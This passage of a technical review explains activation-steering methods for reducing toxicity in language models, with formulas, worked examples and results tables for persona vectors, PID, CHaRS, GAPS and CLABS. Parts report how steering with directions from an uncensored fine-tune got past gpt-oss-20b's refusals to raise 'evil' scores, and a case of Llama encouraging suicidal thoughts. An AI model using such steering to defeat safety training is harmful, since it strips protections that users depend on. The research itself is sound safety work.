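Let h be the residual-stream vector of one token and α a positive steering coefficient. The three basic operations are:

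Addition: h′ = h + αv

Subtraction: h′ = h − αv

Projection removal: h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) · v

The dot product h·v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖v‖² is the dot product of v with itself. Dividing h·v by ‖v‖² gives the component of h along v as a multiple of v. Projection removal subtracts that multiple of v from h, so it needs no separately chosen coefficient.

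A real residual stream has thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the toxic answers have the mean activation (2, 1, 0) and the neutral answers have the mean activation (0, 1, 1). The direction is their difference, v = (2, 0, −1), and ‖v‖² = 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. If a token has the activation h = (3, 2, 1), its dot product with v is 6 + 0 − 1 = 5, so h contains 5/5 = 1 copy of v.

| Operation | Result | Copies of v left |
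|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2, 1) | 1 |
| Subtract 0.5v | (2, 2, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| Projection removal | (1, 2, 2) | 0 |

The middle entry never changes, because the two groups of answers did not differ there. Subtracting 0.5v halves the component along v, and projection removal reduces it to zero.

The two operations differ more on a token that is already harmless. The neutral mean (0, 1, 1) contains −0.2 copies of v. Subtracting 0.5v turns it into (−1, 1, 1.5), with −0.7 copies, which is further from the toxic mean than a neutral answer would normally be. Projection removal has the opposite problem. It brings the component up to zero and so moves the token slightly towards the toxic mean. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, avoid this by removing the component only where it is positive:

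h′ = h − (max(0, h·v) / ‖v‖²) · v

This version leaves the neutral token unchanged and still gives (1, 2, 2) for the toxic one.

Coefficients from different papers are not directly comparable, because directions and residual streams vary in length. In the example, 0.5v has a length of about 1.1 and h a length of about 3.7, so the subtraction amounts to 30 per cent of h. With a residual stream ten times as long, the same subtraction would hardly matter. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore measure the average length μ of the residual stream at the layer and use

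h′ = h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

so that c is the size of the change as a fraction of the usual length. A negative c subtracts the direction.

### From pairs of prompts to persona vectors

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes the earliest of these methods, activation addition, which needs only one pair of contrasting prompts. The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, takes the difference between their activations at one layer, multiplies it by a coefficient and adds the result while the model processes the user's prompt. One application was to make text more "loving". A direction from a single pair can pick up accidental features of the prompts' wording as well as the intended trait.

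Later methods used more examples. Inference-time intervention (2023) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise a property from the activations, then used the probe's direction to make answers more truthful. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) subtracts the average activation over a sample of general training text from the average over examples of the target property, so the experimenter doesn't have to write opposite examples. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues tested on Llama 2 in 2024, averages the difference in activations over many contrasting examples.

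Chen and colleagues applied this to personality traits in 2025 and called the resulting directions persona vectors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their main addition was automation. The user supplies only a description of the trait in ordinary language, and other models write the instructions and questions and judge the answers. Developers can also use a persona vector to monitor a trait without changing it, or add the vector during fine-tuning so the weights don't need to learn the trait.

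Apart from mean-centring, these methods differ mainly in where v comes from and which tokens they change. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) show in *Steer Like the LLM* that activation addition, inference-time intervention, contrastive activation addition and persona vectors all use the same formula, h + αv, when the model runs.

### Which traits respond to steering

The persona vector experiments by Chen and colleagues covered only a few traits. Zeng and colleagues tested 53: the 19 general ones, 17 describing therapists, 8 describing primary-school teachers and 9 describing agents that carry out tasks on their own.

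They classified each trait by two numbers. The baseline B is the trait expression score without steering. The gain Δ is the increase in that score when the steering coefficient goes from 0 to 2.5, averaged over the layers tested.

- A trait is natural if B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
- It is steerable if B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with a rising trend in at least one layer.
- It is intractable if B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or if extraction fails.

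| Traits | Number | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Therapist | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Teacher | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Optimism in gpt-oss-20b, which started at 76.0 and gained 10.3 points, fits none of the definitions, but the paper counts it as steerable. The overall pattern does not depend on the exact thresholds. Moving the baseline threshold to 65 or 75 changed no labels, and moving the gain threshold to 5 or 15 changed at most 10 traits per model.

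The models were easiest to push towards behaviour that developers normally discourage. In Qwen3-8B, impoliteness rose by 40.8 points on average, second only to hyperbole, which rose by 42.3. None of the ten therapist traits that a psychologist had marked as undesirable was natural in either model. So the directions for rude and hostile behaviour are easy to find in Qwen3-8B, and anyone who can run the model can use them to make it ruder.

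However, the experiment only amplified traits, so it does not show that subtraction works equally well. A trait that starts at 95 on the 100-point scale can gain at most 5 points, so it will count as natural however strongly its direction affects the model. With subtraction, the limit is at the low end of the scale. If a model scores 3 for impoliteness on ordinary questions, subtracting the direction can lower the score by only 3 points, so testing suppression requires prompts that draw out rudeness, such as the challenging ones from RealToxicityPrompts.

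Adding a trait's direction did not always strengthen the trait. Adding the humour direction to gpt-oss-20b lowered the humour score by 27.4 points on average, and adding the empathy direction lowered the empathy score by 8.4. The effect of subtraction therefore needs to be measured separately. Zeng and colleagues list the lack of systematic tests with negative coefficients as a limitation. They also did not compare their directions with random vectors of the same length, so some of the changes could come from disturbing the model in general. Moskvoretskii and colleagues included random controls, but they too studied amplification.

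Steering can at least reduce toxicity in a small model, as the DeStein results on GPT-2 Large showed, though the text became less natural.

### When the model refuses to write the examples

Because gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, there was no positive mean for that trait, and so no difference to calculate.

Zeng and colleagues solved this by extracting the direction from AMORAL-GPT-OSS, another developer's fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b. This version puts completing a request ahead of honesty and consent. Its answers averaged 55.6 for evil under evil instructions and 3.8 under the opposite instructions. When Zeng and colleagues added the direction to the original model, the evil score reached 61.6 at layer 14 with a coefficient of 2.5.

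The standard deviation at that setting was 44.4. For scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 61.6, the largest possible standard deviation is about 49, so most answers must have been either very evil or hardly evil. The model's written reasoning helps to explain the split. In some cases it included a remark that the response was heading towards harmful content, and the model then returned to an answer that followed its safety policy.

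A developer who wants to make a well-behaved chatbot less hostile could face the same obstacle. The better the chatbot's training, the less likely it may be to write the hostile examples needed to extract the direction. One solution is to take the direction from a less restricted related model. Another might be to run the chatbot on hostile text written by someone else, as mean-centring allows, since a model also produces activations when it reads. Zeng and colleagues did not test that option, and a direction extracted from hostile text the model reads could differ from one extracted from hostile text it writes.

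### Combining two directions

Toxic output can involve several traits at once, so a developer may want to subtract more than one direction. Zeng and colleagues tested combinations by adding the two directions for each of the 171 pairs of the 19 general traits to Qwen3-8B, at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5 for each direction. They then compared each trait's score in the pair with the highest score it reached alone.

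A pair counted as constructive if both traits still scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points. A pair was dominant if one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other lost more than 20 points, and destructive if both lost more than 20.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

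All 40 destructive pairs consisted of two steerable traits. Many included anger, impoliteness or sarcasm, and both anger and sarcasm formed destructive pairs with evil. The pairing of sarcasm and evil is surprising because the two traits seem compatible. The directions in destructive pairs were also more similar than those in constructive pairs, with average cosine similarities of 0.24 and 0.13.

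The combined change may have been too large. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to one about 1.4 times as long as either, and the sum is longer if they point in similar directions. If the larger change made the text less coherent, both trait scores could fall without any conflict between the traits. The classification uses only trait scores, so it cannot separate these two explanations.

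Subtracting two overlapping directions together would lower the component along each by more than subtracting that direction alone. If anger and impoliteness had equally long directions with a similarity of 0.24, subtracting one copy of each would lower the component along anger by 24% more than subtracting anger alone. The experimenter would therefore need to choose the two coefficients together, even if each had worked well alone.

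### When trait directions form

Training a model to be polite might remove its hostile directions or leave them in place but make them less active. To investigate this, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points during OLMo-3-7B's pretraining, the long first round of training on general text.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They may form even earlier, because extraction only works once the model can write coherent examples. The traits developed at different speeds. Steering towards evil reached full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour could barely be steered even at the end. The directions also kept changing. The earliest could already steer the model, although their cosine similarity with the final versions was only about 0.3.

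Directions from the base model still increased the traits after further training had turned it into a chatbot. The experimenters added these directions after each of the three stages of this training. Fine-tuning on example conversations weakened the effect only for impoliteness. The effect for evil and sycophancy fell mainly during preference training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed little.

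The results were similar in a second model, Apertus-8B, though its earliest available checkpoint came after 1.4 per cent of pretraining. The main exception was the evil trait, where directions from before the 13-trillion-token mark had almost no effect on the Apertus chatbot. Preference training may sometimes do more than weaken a trait, or the direction may have changed too much by the time the chatbot was trained.

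These findings suggest that a polite chatbot can still contain the directions for rudeness and malice that its base model learned. Using the base model is also another way to get around refusals, because it will usually continue a story about a malicious character that a chatbot would refuse to play. Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that developers should intervene during pretraining, for instance by filtering the data, but they did not test whether that would prevent the directions from forming.

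### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who can steer a model can also prompt or fine-tune it, so steering needs to offer some advantage over both. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of these methods. It used 500 concepts at each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary answers. The paper then tested how well each method brought the concept into answers to unrelated instructions.

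A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

Score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so a method can't do well by mentioning the concept constantly and ignoring the question. For the steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues chose the coefficient for each concept using half of the instructions and calculated the score on the other half. The table averages their results over the two layers.

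| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuned edits to activations (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned added weights (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Single direction, trained (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Single direction, difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting was clearly best in the larger model, where the difference of means scored less than a quarter as high. The difference of means used the same addition formula as the trained direction, so the formula alone does not explain its low score. It captures how two sets of texts differ, but it is calculated without testing whether adding it produces good answers. It was much better at recognising concepts. Given one text with a concept and one without, it scored the right one higher about 94 per cent of the time, at least as good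 as any other method. A direction can therefore be useful for detecting a trait even when steering with it works poorly.

*AxBench* is only indirect evidence about toxicity. Its concepts came from automatic descriptions of features inside Gemma, and many concern particular words or topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Methods were scored on adding a concept that would otherwise be absent, whereas detoxification removes something the model might write anyway. The experiment also used layers that had sparse autoencoders available, which were not necessarily the best layers for the difference of means.

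Later work has narrowed the gap with prompting, whose own score has barely changed. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* repeated the prompting test on Gemma-2-9B and reported a score of 1.079, close to the original. Jørgensen and Hansen returned to sparse autoencoder features, which had done worst of the methods in the table. They matched features with the tags that people give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On Gemma-2-9B, several sets of these features came close to the original LoRA score, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for a finished product.

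Heyman and Vandeputte studied why prompting works better than steering. They ran models on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and measured how much the prompt changed the activations at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Standard steering adds the same amount at every token, so it may be too weak at the tokens that matter and do needless damage at the rest. When they trained a small function to set the steering strength for each token, steering compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench* and on personality traits.

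The method of Wu, Yu and colleagues is closer to what detoxification needs, because it trains a direction for both adding and removing a concept. It uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. The direction is trained so that adding it should make the answer with the concept more likely, and removing the positive component along it should make the other answer more likely. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the method substantially narrowed the gap with prompting on adding concepts.

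When the task was to suppress a concept, the new training matched ordinary training on Gemma-2 and did better on the larger Gemma-3 models. It also withstood attacks in which the user's message got a model to mention the concept despite a prompt telling it not to. This could be an important advantage for reducing toxicity, since a hostile user can argue against an instruction in the prompt but has no direct access to the activations. However, the experiment suppressed topics and simple rules rather than hostility, so it does not show how much toxic output the method would prevent under the same attacks.

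## Choosing when and how strongly to steer

Steering every token with the same strength can be too weak for toxic text and still damage harmless text. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in Gemma 2 2B, a base model. When they steered every token away from toxicity, the perplexity of the model's answers to ordinary instructions rose from 23.0 to 41.2, and repeated phrases became much more common.

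In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why much of a constant push is wasted. Many of the numbers in the residual stream carry little information about toxicity, so changing them only disturbs the model. Others carry information but may already have a value typical of harmless text. Pushing them further doesn't make the text less toxic, and it gives later layers activations unlike those they normally receive.

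### Reading a trade-off curve

Researchers compare two steering methods by running each at several coefficients and plotting toxicity against perplexity, with one point per coefficient. Each curve starts at the unsteered model. As the coefficient grows, toxicity usually falls and perplexity rises. The better method's curve runs closer to the corner where both are low. If the curves cross, one method is better for light steering and the other for strong steering.

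Comparing methods by a single point from each curve can give the wrong answer. Suppose method A reaches 1.0 per cent toxicity at a perplexity of 16, and method B reaches 1.5 per cent at 14.5. A seems to detoxify better. But if B reaches 0.8 per cent at a perplexity of 16 with a larger coefficient, B is better, and A only looked better because the experimenter had applied it more strongly.

A fair comparison of steering methods therefore requires equal damage to the model. Fereidouni and colleagues decide in advance that steering may raise perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by at most 5 per cent and lower the MMLU score by at most 3 per cent, relative to the unsteered model. For each method, they then choose the coefficient that gives the lowest toxicity within those limits. Gemma-3 4B starts at a perplexity of 16.06, so its ceiling is about 16.9. Their MMLU score is the average probability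 that the model gives to the correct option, which falls more smoothly than the share of correct answers.

### Learning a map from toxic to neutral activations

Transport methods make the size of the push depend on the activation. They look for a map that turns the distribution of toxic activations into the distribution of neutral ones while moving everything as little as possible. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, explain how ordinary steering fits into this picture. If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, the best map adds the difference of means to every activation, as ordinary steering does. If the spreads differ, the best map for a single number x is

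T(x) = m₂ + (s₂ / s₁) · (x − m₁)

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the toxic activations, and m₂ and s₂ those of the neutral ones.

Suppose the toxic activations have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and the neutral ones have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The map takes an activation of 10 to 4, 6 to 2, and 2 to 0. It moves the most toxic activation by 6 and the least toxic by 2, whereas a constant push would move each by 4. The map still alters harmless text, since it moves an activation of 2, which is average for neutral text, but it does less damage than a constant push.

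Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) introduced Linear-AcT, which learns a map of this general form, a stretch plus a shift, from examples, and Mean-AcT, which learns only the shift. Experimenters can fit either method one layer at a time, applying each layer's correction before collecting activations at the next. Otherwise, the second layer's correction would target a difference that the first layer's correction had already reduced.

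One map for all toxic text is still crude if insults and threats have different activations. CHaRS, the method of Abdullaev and colleagues, sorts the toxic activations into K clusters with centres aᵢ and the neutral ones into K clusters with centres bⱼ. It then matches toxic clusters to nearby neutral clusters. The number Pᵢⱼ records how much of toxic cluster i goes to neutral cluster j. For a new activation x, CHaRS averages the shifts between matched clusters and gives more weight to clusters near x:

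T(x) = x + α · Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(x) · (bⱼ − aᵢ)

wᵢⱼ(x) = Pᵢⱼ · k(x, aᵢ) / Σₚq Pₚq · k(x, aₚ)

k(x, a) = exp( −‖x − a‖² / 2σ² )

The function k is close to 1 when x is near a centre and shrinks with distance, at a rate set by σ. If one cluster consisted of threats, a token near it would get mostly the shift for threats. The clusters have no labels, though, and need not match any human category. With K = 1, the formula reduces to difference-of-means steering. The weights add up to 1, so CHaRS also shifts harmless tokens.

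Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The models they tested seem to be base versions, since the paper labels instruction-tuned models "Instruct" elsewhere. They measured the percentage of toxic continuations separately with a RoBERTa classifier and with Llama3-8B-Instruct as a judge.

| Model and method | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, judge (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
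|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 2.93 | 10.77 | 14.40 | 53.03 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.67 | 4.60 | 14.62 | 51.77 |
| CHaRS | 0.53 | 3.63 | 15.06 | 50.69 |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 4.80 | 14.60 | 9.17 | 65.52 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.93 | 7.73 | 9.32 | 64.64 |
| CHaRS | 1.23 | 4.80 | 9.85 | 64.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 3.43 | 10.27 | 10.13 | 74.26 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.80 | 6.10 | 10.36 | 73.65 |
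| CHaRS | 1.03 | 4.97 | 10.61 | 73.41 |

CHaRS left 43 per cent less toxicity than Linear-AcT in Qwen2.5-7B, 36 per cent less in Llama3-8B and 21 per cent less in Gemma2-2B, as measured by the classifier. A variant that keeps only the main differences between the cluster shifts did about as well as CHaRS on the classifier's measure and somewhat better on the judge's. In Llama3-8B, the variant left 42 per cent less toxicity than Linear-AcT on the judge's measure.

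CHaRS had higher Wikipedia perplexity and lower MMLU scores than Linear-AcT in all three models, so the figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that CHaRS does no more harm to general ability. In Llama3-8B, Linear-AcT raised perplexity by 1.6 per cent, while CHaRS raised it by 7.4 per cent, above the 5 per cent limit of Fereidouni and colleagues. A stronger setting of Linear-AcT might have closed part of the gap in toxicity. The results show that using clusters can lower toxicity further, but not whether it can do so without more damage to general ability.

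### Correcting what earlier layers left behind

Steering at one layer rarely removes the whole difference between toxic and neutral text, and later layers can rebuild some of it. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) treat this as a control engineering problem in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. Ordinary steering resembles a cruise control that opens the throttle in proportion to how far the car is below its set speed. On a steady climb, the car settles slightly below that speed, because at the set speed it would get no extra throttle.

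Engineers usually solve this with a PID controller, which adds an integral and a derivative term to the proportional one. Let r(k) be the mean neutral activation at layer k minus the mean toxic activation there, measured with the earlier layers already steered. PID steering adds to the residual stream at layer k the vector

u(k) = K_P · r(k) + K_I · [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_D · [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The first term corrects the current gap. The second adds up the gaps at earlier layers, so the push grows if a small gap persists. That push can carry the activations past the target, so the third term reduces it when the gap is closing quickly. For example, if the gaps at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2 along some direction, and the three constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the push at the third layer is 2 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 2.65.

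Nguyen and colleagues tracked the average gap through the layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With the first term alone, the gap shrank but settled above zero. Adding the second, integral term brought it to zero after a large overshoot, and the third term made the overshoot smaller. Their proof is more limited than the plot may suggest, since the integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that steering can affect.

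PID steering uses feedback from layer to layer while the experimenters calculate the vectors, but not from token to token while the model writes. Once they have calculated u(k), every token gets the same push at layer k. PID steering is therefore a better-calculated constant push, and it still affects harmless text.

The toxicity experiment again used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a RoBERTa classifier and Llama3-8B-Instruct as judge. The models, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, again seem to be base versions. All steered rows below use the layer-by-layer procedure.

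| Model and method | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, judge (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 4.17 | 13.42 | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.00 | 4.13 | 14.98 | 51.5 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.68 | 3.23 | 14.92 | 51.8 |
| PID | 0.51 | 2.90 | 15.22 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 5.80 | 15.00 | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.68 | 6.47 | 9.48 | 64.5 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.21 | 5.09 | 9.83 | 64.2 |
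| PID | 0.72 | 4.36 | 9.56 | 64.5 |

The paper reports that PID steering lowers toxicity by a factor of up to 8.2 in Gemma2-2B and 8.1 in Llama3-8B according to both the classifier and the judge, but these figures hold only for the classifier. The judge's ratings fell by a factor of 4.6 in Gemma2-2B and 3.4 in Llama3-8B. The ratios are also unstable when so little toxicity remains. The classifier score for Llama3-8B was 0.72 with a spread of 0.49 over ten runs, so a typical run could have given a factor of 5 or of 25.

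The comparison with Mean-AcT is more informative, because PID steering is Mean-AcT with the two extra terms. In Llama3-8B, PID had lower toxicity, lower Wikipedia perplexity and slightly higher MMLU, although the text it generated was a little less predictable when scored by a second model, Mistral-7B. In Gemma2-2B, PID also reduced toxicity further than Mean-AcT but worsened both Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU more, so the lower toxicity may partly reflect a stronger push. A more flexible map may not always be better, since Linear-AcT did worse than Mean-AcT's plain shift in every column of the table for Gemma2-2B.

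PID and CHaRS can't be ranked against each other from these tables because unsteered Gemma2-2B scored 4.17 per cent in one experiment and 2.93 per cent in the other, even though both used the same kind of classifier and the same number of prompts.

### Gates that leave harmless text alone

A gate is a factor g(h) between 0 and 1 that depends on the current activation. With v as the toxic direction, gated subtraction is

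h′ = h − α · g(h) · v

When g(h) is 0, the token is unchanged. Fereidouni and colleagues tested two gates from other researchers. CAST (conditional activation steering) compares the activation with a separately extracted condition direction and switches steering fully on or off at a threshold. DSAS (dynamically scaled activation steering) sets the steering strength using the output of a probe trained to recognise toxicity, so a borderline token is partially steered.

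Both gates still change the whole vector once they open. GAPS, the method of Fereidouni and colleagues, adds two more gates that work on each entry of the vector separately. (The paper calls these entries neurons, but they are positions in the residual stream.) The first of the two is fixed in advance. For each entry d, take a random toxic example and a random neutral one, and let A_d be the probability that the toxic one has the higher value. An entry with A_d = 0.5 says nothing about toxicity. GAPS keeps the entry only if

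|A_d − 0.5| > 7 · √[ (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₂) ]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of toxic and neutral examples. The square root is the standard deviation that A_d would have by chance. With the 5,000 examples of each kind in the toxicity experiment, an entry passes if A_d is below about 0.46 or above about 0.54. This is a fairly low bar, since it admits entries that separate toxic from neutral text only slightly, provided they do so reliably.

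The other gate works at every token. It fits one bell curve to an entry's values in toxic text and another to its values in neutral text, and steers the entry only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. If the toxic mean is 2, the neutral mean is 0 and the spreads are equal, the boundary is 1, so an entry with a value of 1.5 is steered but one with a value of 0.4 is not.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B on 500 toxic prompts, with ten continuations per prompt. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a RoBERTa classifier labelled toxic, at the best coefficient within the damage limits described above.

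| Method | Gemma-3 4B: toxic (%) | Perplexity | MMLU | Qwen-3 1.7B: toxic (%) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 16.06 | 0.586 | 6.42 | 13.43 | 0.539 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 15.88 | 0.570 | 3.56 | 14.00 | 0.550 |
| CAST + GAPS | 2.14 | 15.70 | 0.569 | 2.12 | 14.02 | 0.546 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 15.76 | 0.573 | 4.06 | 13.80 | 0.545 |
| DSAS + GAPS | 0.48 | 16.54 | 0.569 | 2.32 | 14.07 | 0.538 |

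About 6.5 per cent of 5,000 continuations by Gemma-3 were toxic without steering, 3.5 per cent with DSAS and 0.48 per cent with DSAS and GAPS. Most of the gain came from the gate that works at every token. With DSAS in Qwen-3, that gate alone lowered the toxic share to 1.86 per cent, less than with both gates. In Gemma-3, it lowered the share to 1.26 per cent, compared with 0.48 per cent for both gates.

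The researchers chose the factor of 7 on the same Gemma-3 task that gives the best result, so that result could somewhat overstate how well the method works. But the choice made little difference, since factors from 5 to 9 gave between 0.40 and 0.70 per cent, all far below the 3.52 per cent for DSAS alone.

The full trade-off curves support the table. Constant steering had the worst balance between toxicity and perplexity in both models. CAST and DSAS did better, and adding GAPS gave equal or lower perplexity at any given toxicity. Steering at layer 18 instead of 15 gave the same ranking. On MMLU, GAPS clearly helped Gemma-3, but in Qwen-3 the methods were about equal except under very strong steering. These curves are better evidence for gates than the previous two tables are for CHaRS and PID, because they compare methods at equal damage to the model, but they cover only two small models.

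### Using the history of the text

CAST, DSAS and GAPS respond to the current activation and keep no running record of how the text has developed. A single rude word in a polite paragraph could therefore be steered as strongly as one in a long tirade. Eshraghi and colleagues added a memory and fixed the fraction of tokens that each method could steer. Their methods all used the same direction and coefficient and differed only in which tokens they steered.

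The simpler gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), has no memory. It measures how far each token lies in the desired direction, here away from toxicity, and steers the tokens that fall below a threshold. Raising the threshold steers more tokens.

The gate with memory, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), standardises the same measurement and calls it sₜ for token t. It compares sₜ with a target s* and keeps a running average of the shortfall:

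eₜ = s* − sₜ

ēₜ = (1 − β) · ēₜ₋₁ + β · eₜ

pₜ = p₀ + κ₁ · eₜ + κ₂ · ēₜ, limited to between 0 and 1

The program then steers token t with probability pₜ. A higher p₀ means more steering overall, so the experimenters adjusted it to reach the permitted fraction. They set β to 0.2, so the running average covered roughly the last five tokens, and set κ₁ to 1 and κ₂ to 0.2. With these values the memory term is a modest correction. It adds 20 per cent to the response when every token falls short by the same amount, and only about 2 per cent when the shortfall alternates with an equal excess.

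The experimenters tested two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on reducing toxicity and on adding fear or sadness. At the smallest fractions of tokens steered, CFP and CLABS changed the target behaviour two to three times as much as steering random tokens or tokens where the model was uncertain. The methods' effects became more similar as the fraction grew, because they were then steering mostly the same tokens.

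A separate test measured the memory's contribution. With half the tokens steered in Gemma 2 2B, steering at random lowered the toxicity score by 0.12, CLABS without memory by 0.21 and full CLABS by 0.24. Perplexity was 9.8, 8.9 and 8.6 respectively, compared with 8.4 for the unsteered model. Choosing tokens by their current activation therefore accounts for most of the benefit over random steering, and the gain from memory is about as large as the variation between runs.

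Eshraghi and colleagues also prove that the feedback in CLABS remains stable for certain settings, but only in a linear approximation of how the model responds to steering. They note that the proof does not predict which gate will work best.

### Steering against a strong prompt

Developers have little use for a gate if a good prompt works just as well, so Eshraghi and colleagues tried to make their prompt baseline as strong as they could. They tested prompts ranging from a one-line request to a structured list of rules. Of those that still gave coherent output, they kept the one with the lowest toxicity on separate texts. This prompt described a "safety-first language model", prohibited slurs, profanity, threats and demeaning language, and instructed the model to turn any offensive opening in a constructive direction.

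CFP and CLABS changed behaviour more than this prompt did, in both models and for all three targets, except at the smallest fractions of steered tokens. The researchers also steered Gemma 2 2B with the toxicity direction while it answered 200 ordinary instructions, and two judge models compared each answer with the unsteered one. A figure above 50 means the judge preferred the steered model.

| Method | Tokens steered | Perplexity | Preferred by GPT-5-mini (%) | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
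|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | None | 23.0 | – | – |
| Prompt | None | 23.5 | 42.4 | 46.3 |
| Constant steering | All | 41.2 | 43.2 | 44.9 |
| Random tokens | Half | 30.2 | 50.1 | 52.3 |
| CFP | Half | 24.5 | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| CLABS | Half | 23.9 | 56.2 | 55.6 |

CLABS resulted in nearly the same perplexity as the prompt, so its advantage does not come from degrading the text more. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

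The paper says that any method that beats this prompt improves on "what prompt engineering alone can achieve". That claim is too broad, because both models are base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. In one example, the models had to continue an angry complaint about a gaming community that contained swearing. The prompted model called the community a "shit show", while the model steered with CLABS complained about attention-seekers without swearing. An instruction-tuned model would probably have followed the prompt's rules more closely, as the strong results for prompting in *AxBench* suggest. Gated steering may still beat prompting in chatbots, but this experiment did not test that.

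### Capping activations on the assistant axis

The methods above target toxicity itself, whereas activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis*, keeps the model close to its standard assistant character. It uses an "assistant axis", which the paper extracted from Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. These models are all instruction-tuned and much larger than those above. Each model answered 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and then answered them again as itself. The axis is the average activation of the standard assistant minus the average over the roles that the model fully adopted.

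To cap an activation h, let a be the axis scaled to length 1 and c = h·a the position of h along it. If L and U are the limits of the normal range, clamping gives

h′ = h + [min(max(c, L), U) − c] · a

When c is inside the range, the bracket is zero and the activation doesn't change. If the range runs from 2 to 6 and c falls to 1, the formula adds one unit of a, which moves the activation back to the edge of the range and, unlike a constant push, no further.

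The axis is somewhat related to hostility. Repeating the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles produced a main dimension that ran from calm, methodical and conscientious at the assistant's end to flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. Capping could therefore prevent hostile characters like the one that appeared in Copilot, without the need to extract a direction for hostility.

According to the paper, capping reduced harmful or bizarre responses without degrading the models' abilities. These included responses to prompts that try to unlock forbidden behaviour by assigning a persona. Capping also mitigated a failure in one conversation, where Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant character while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

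Harmful and bizarre responses are a much wider category than toxic language, so these results can't be compared directly with those for PID or GAPS. Capping also depends on how the standard assistant behaves, so a model that insults people while its activations stay within the normal range would get no correction. The method might interfere with harmless role-play, because steering along the same axis changes how readily a model takes on a character. A novelist who asks for a convincing villain, for example, wants the model to leave its usual range.

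## Acting on single neurons, attention heads and features

The gates and maps described so far all change the residual stream, which holds the combined results of every earlier layer. Steering a model away from hostility can therefore disturb information about grammar, facts or the user's question. *Steering at the Source* suggests that this is why strong steering makes text incoherent. In its experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers could become incoherent while MMLU scores dropped by no more than 0.5 per cent for five of the six traits tested.

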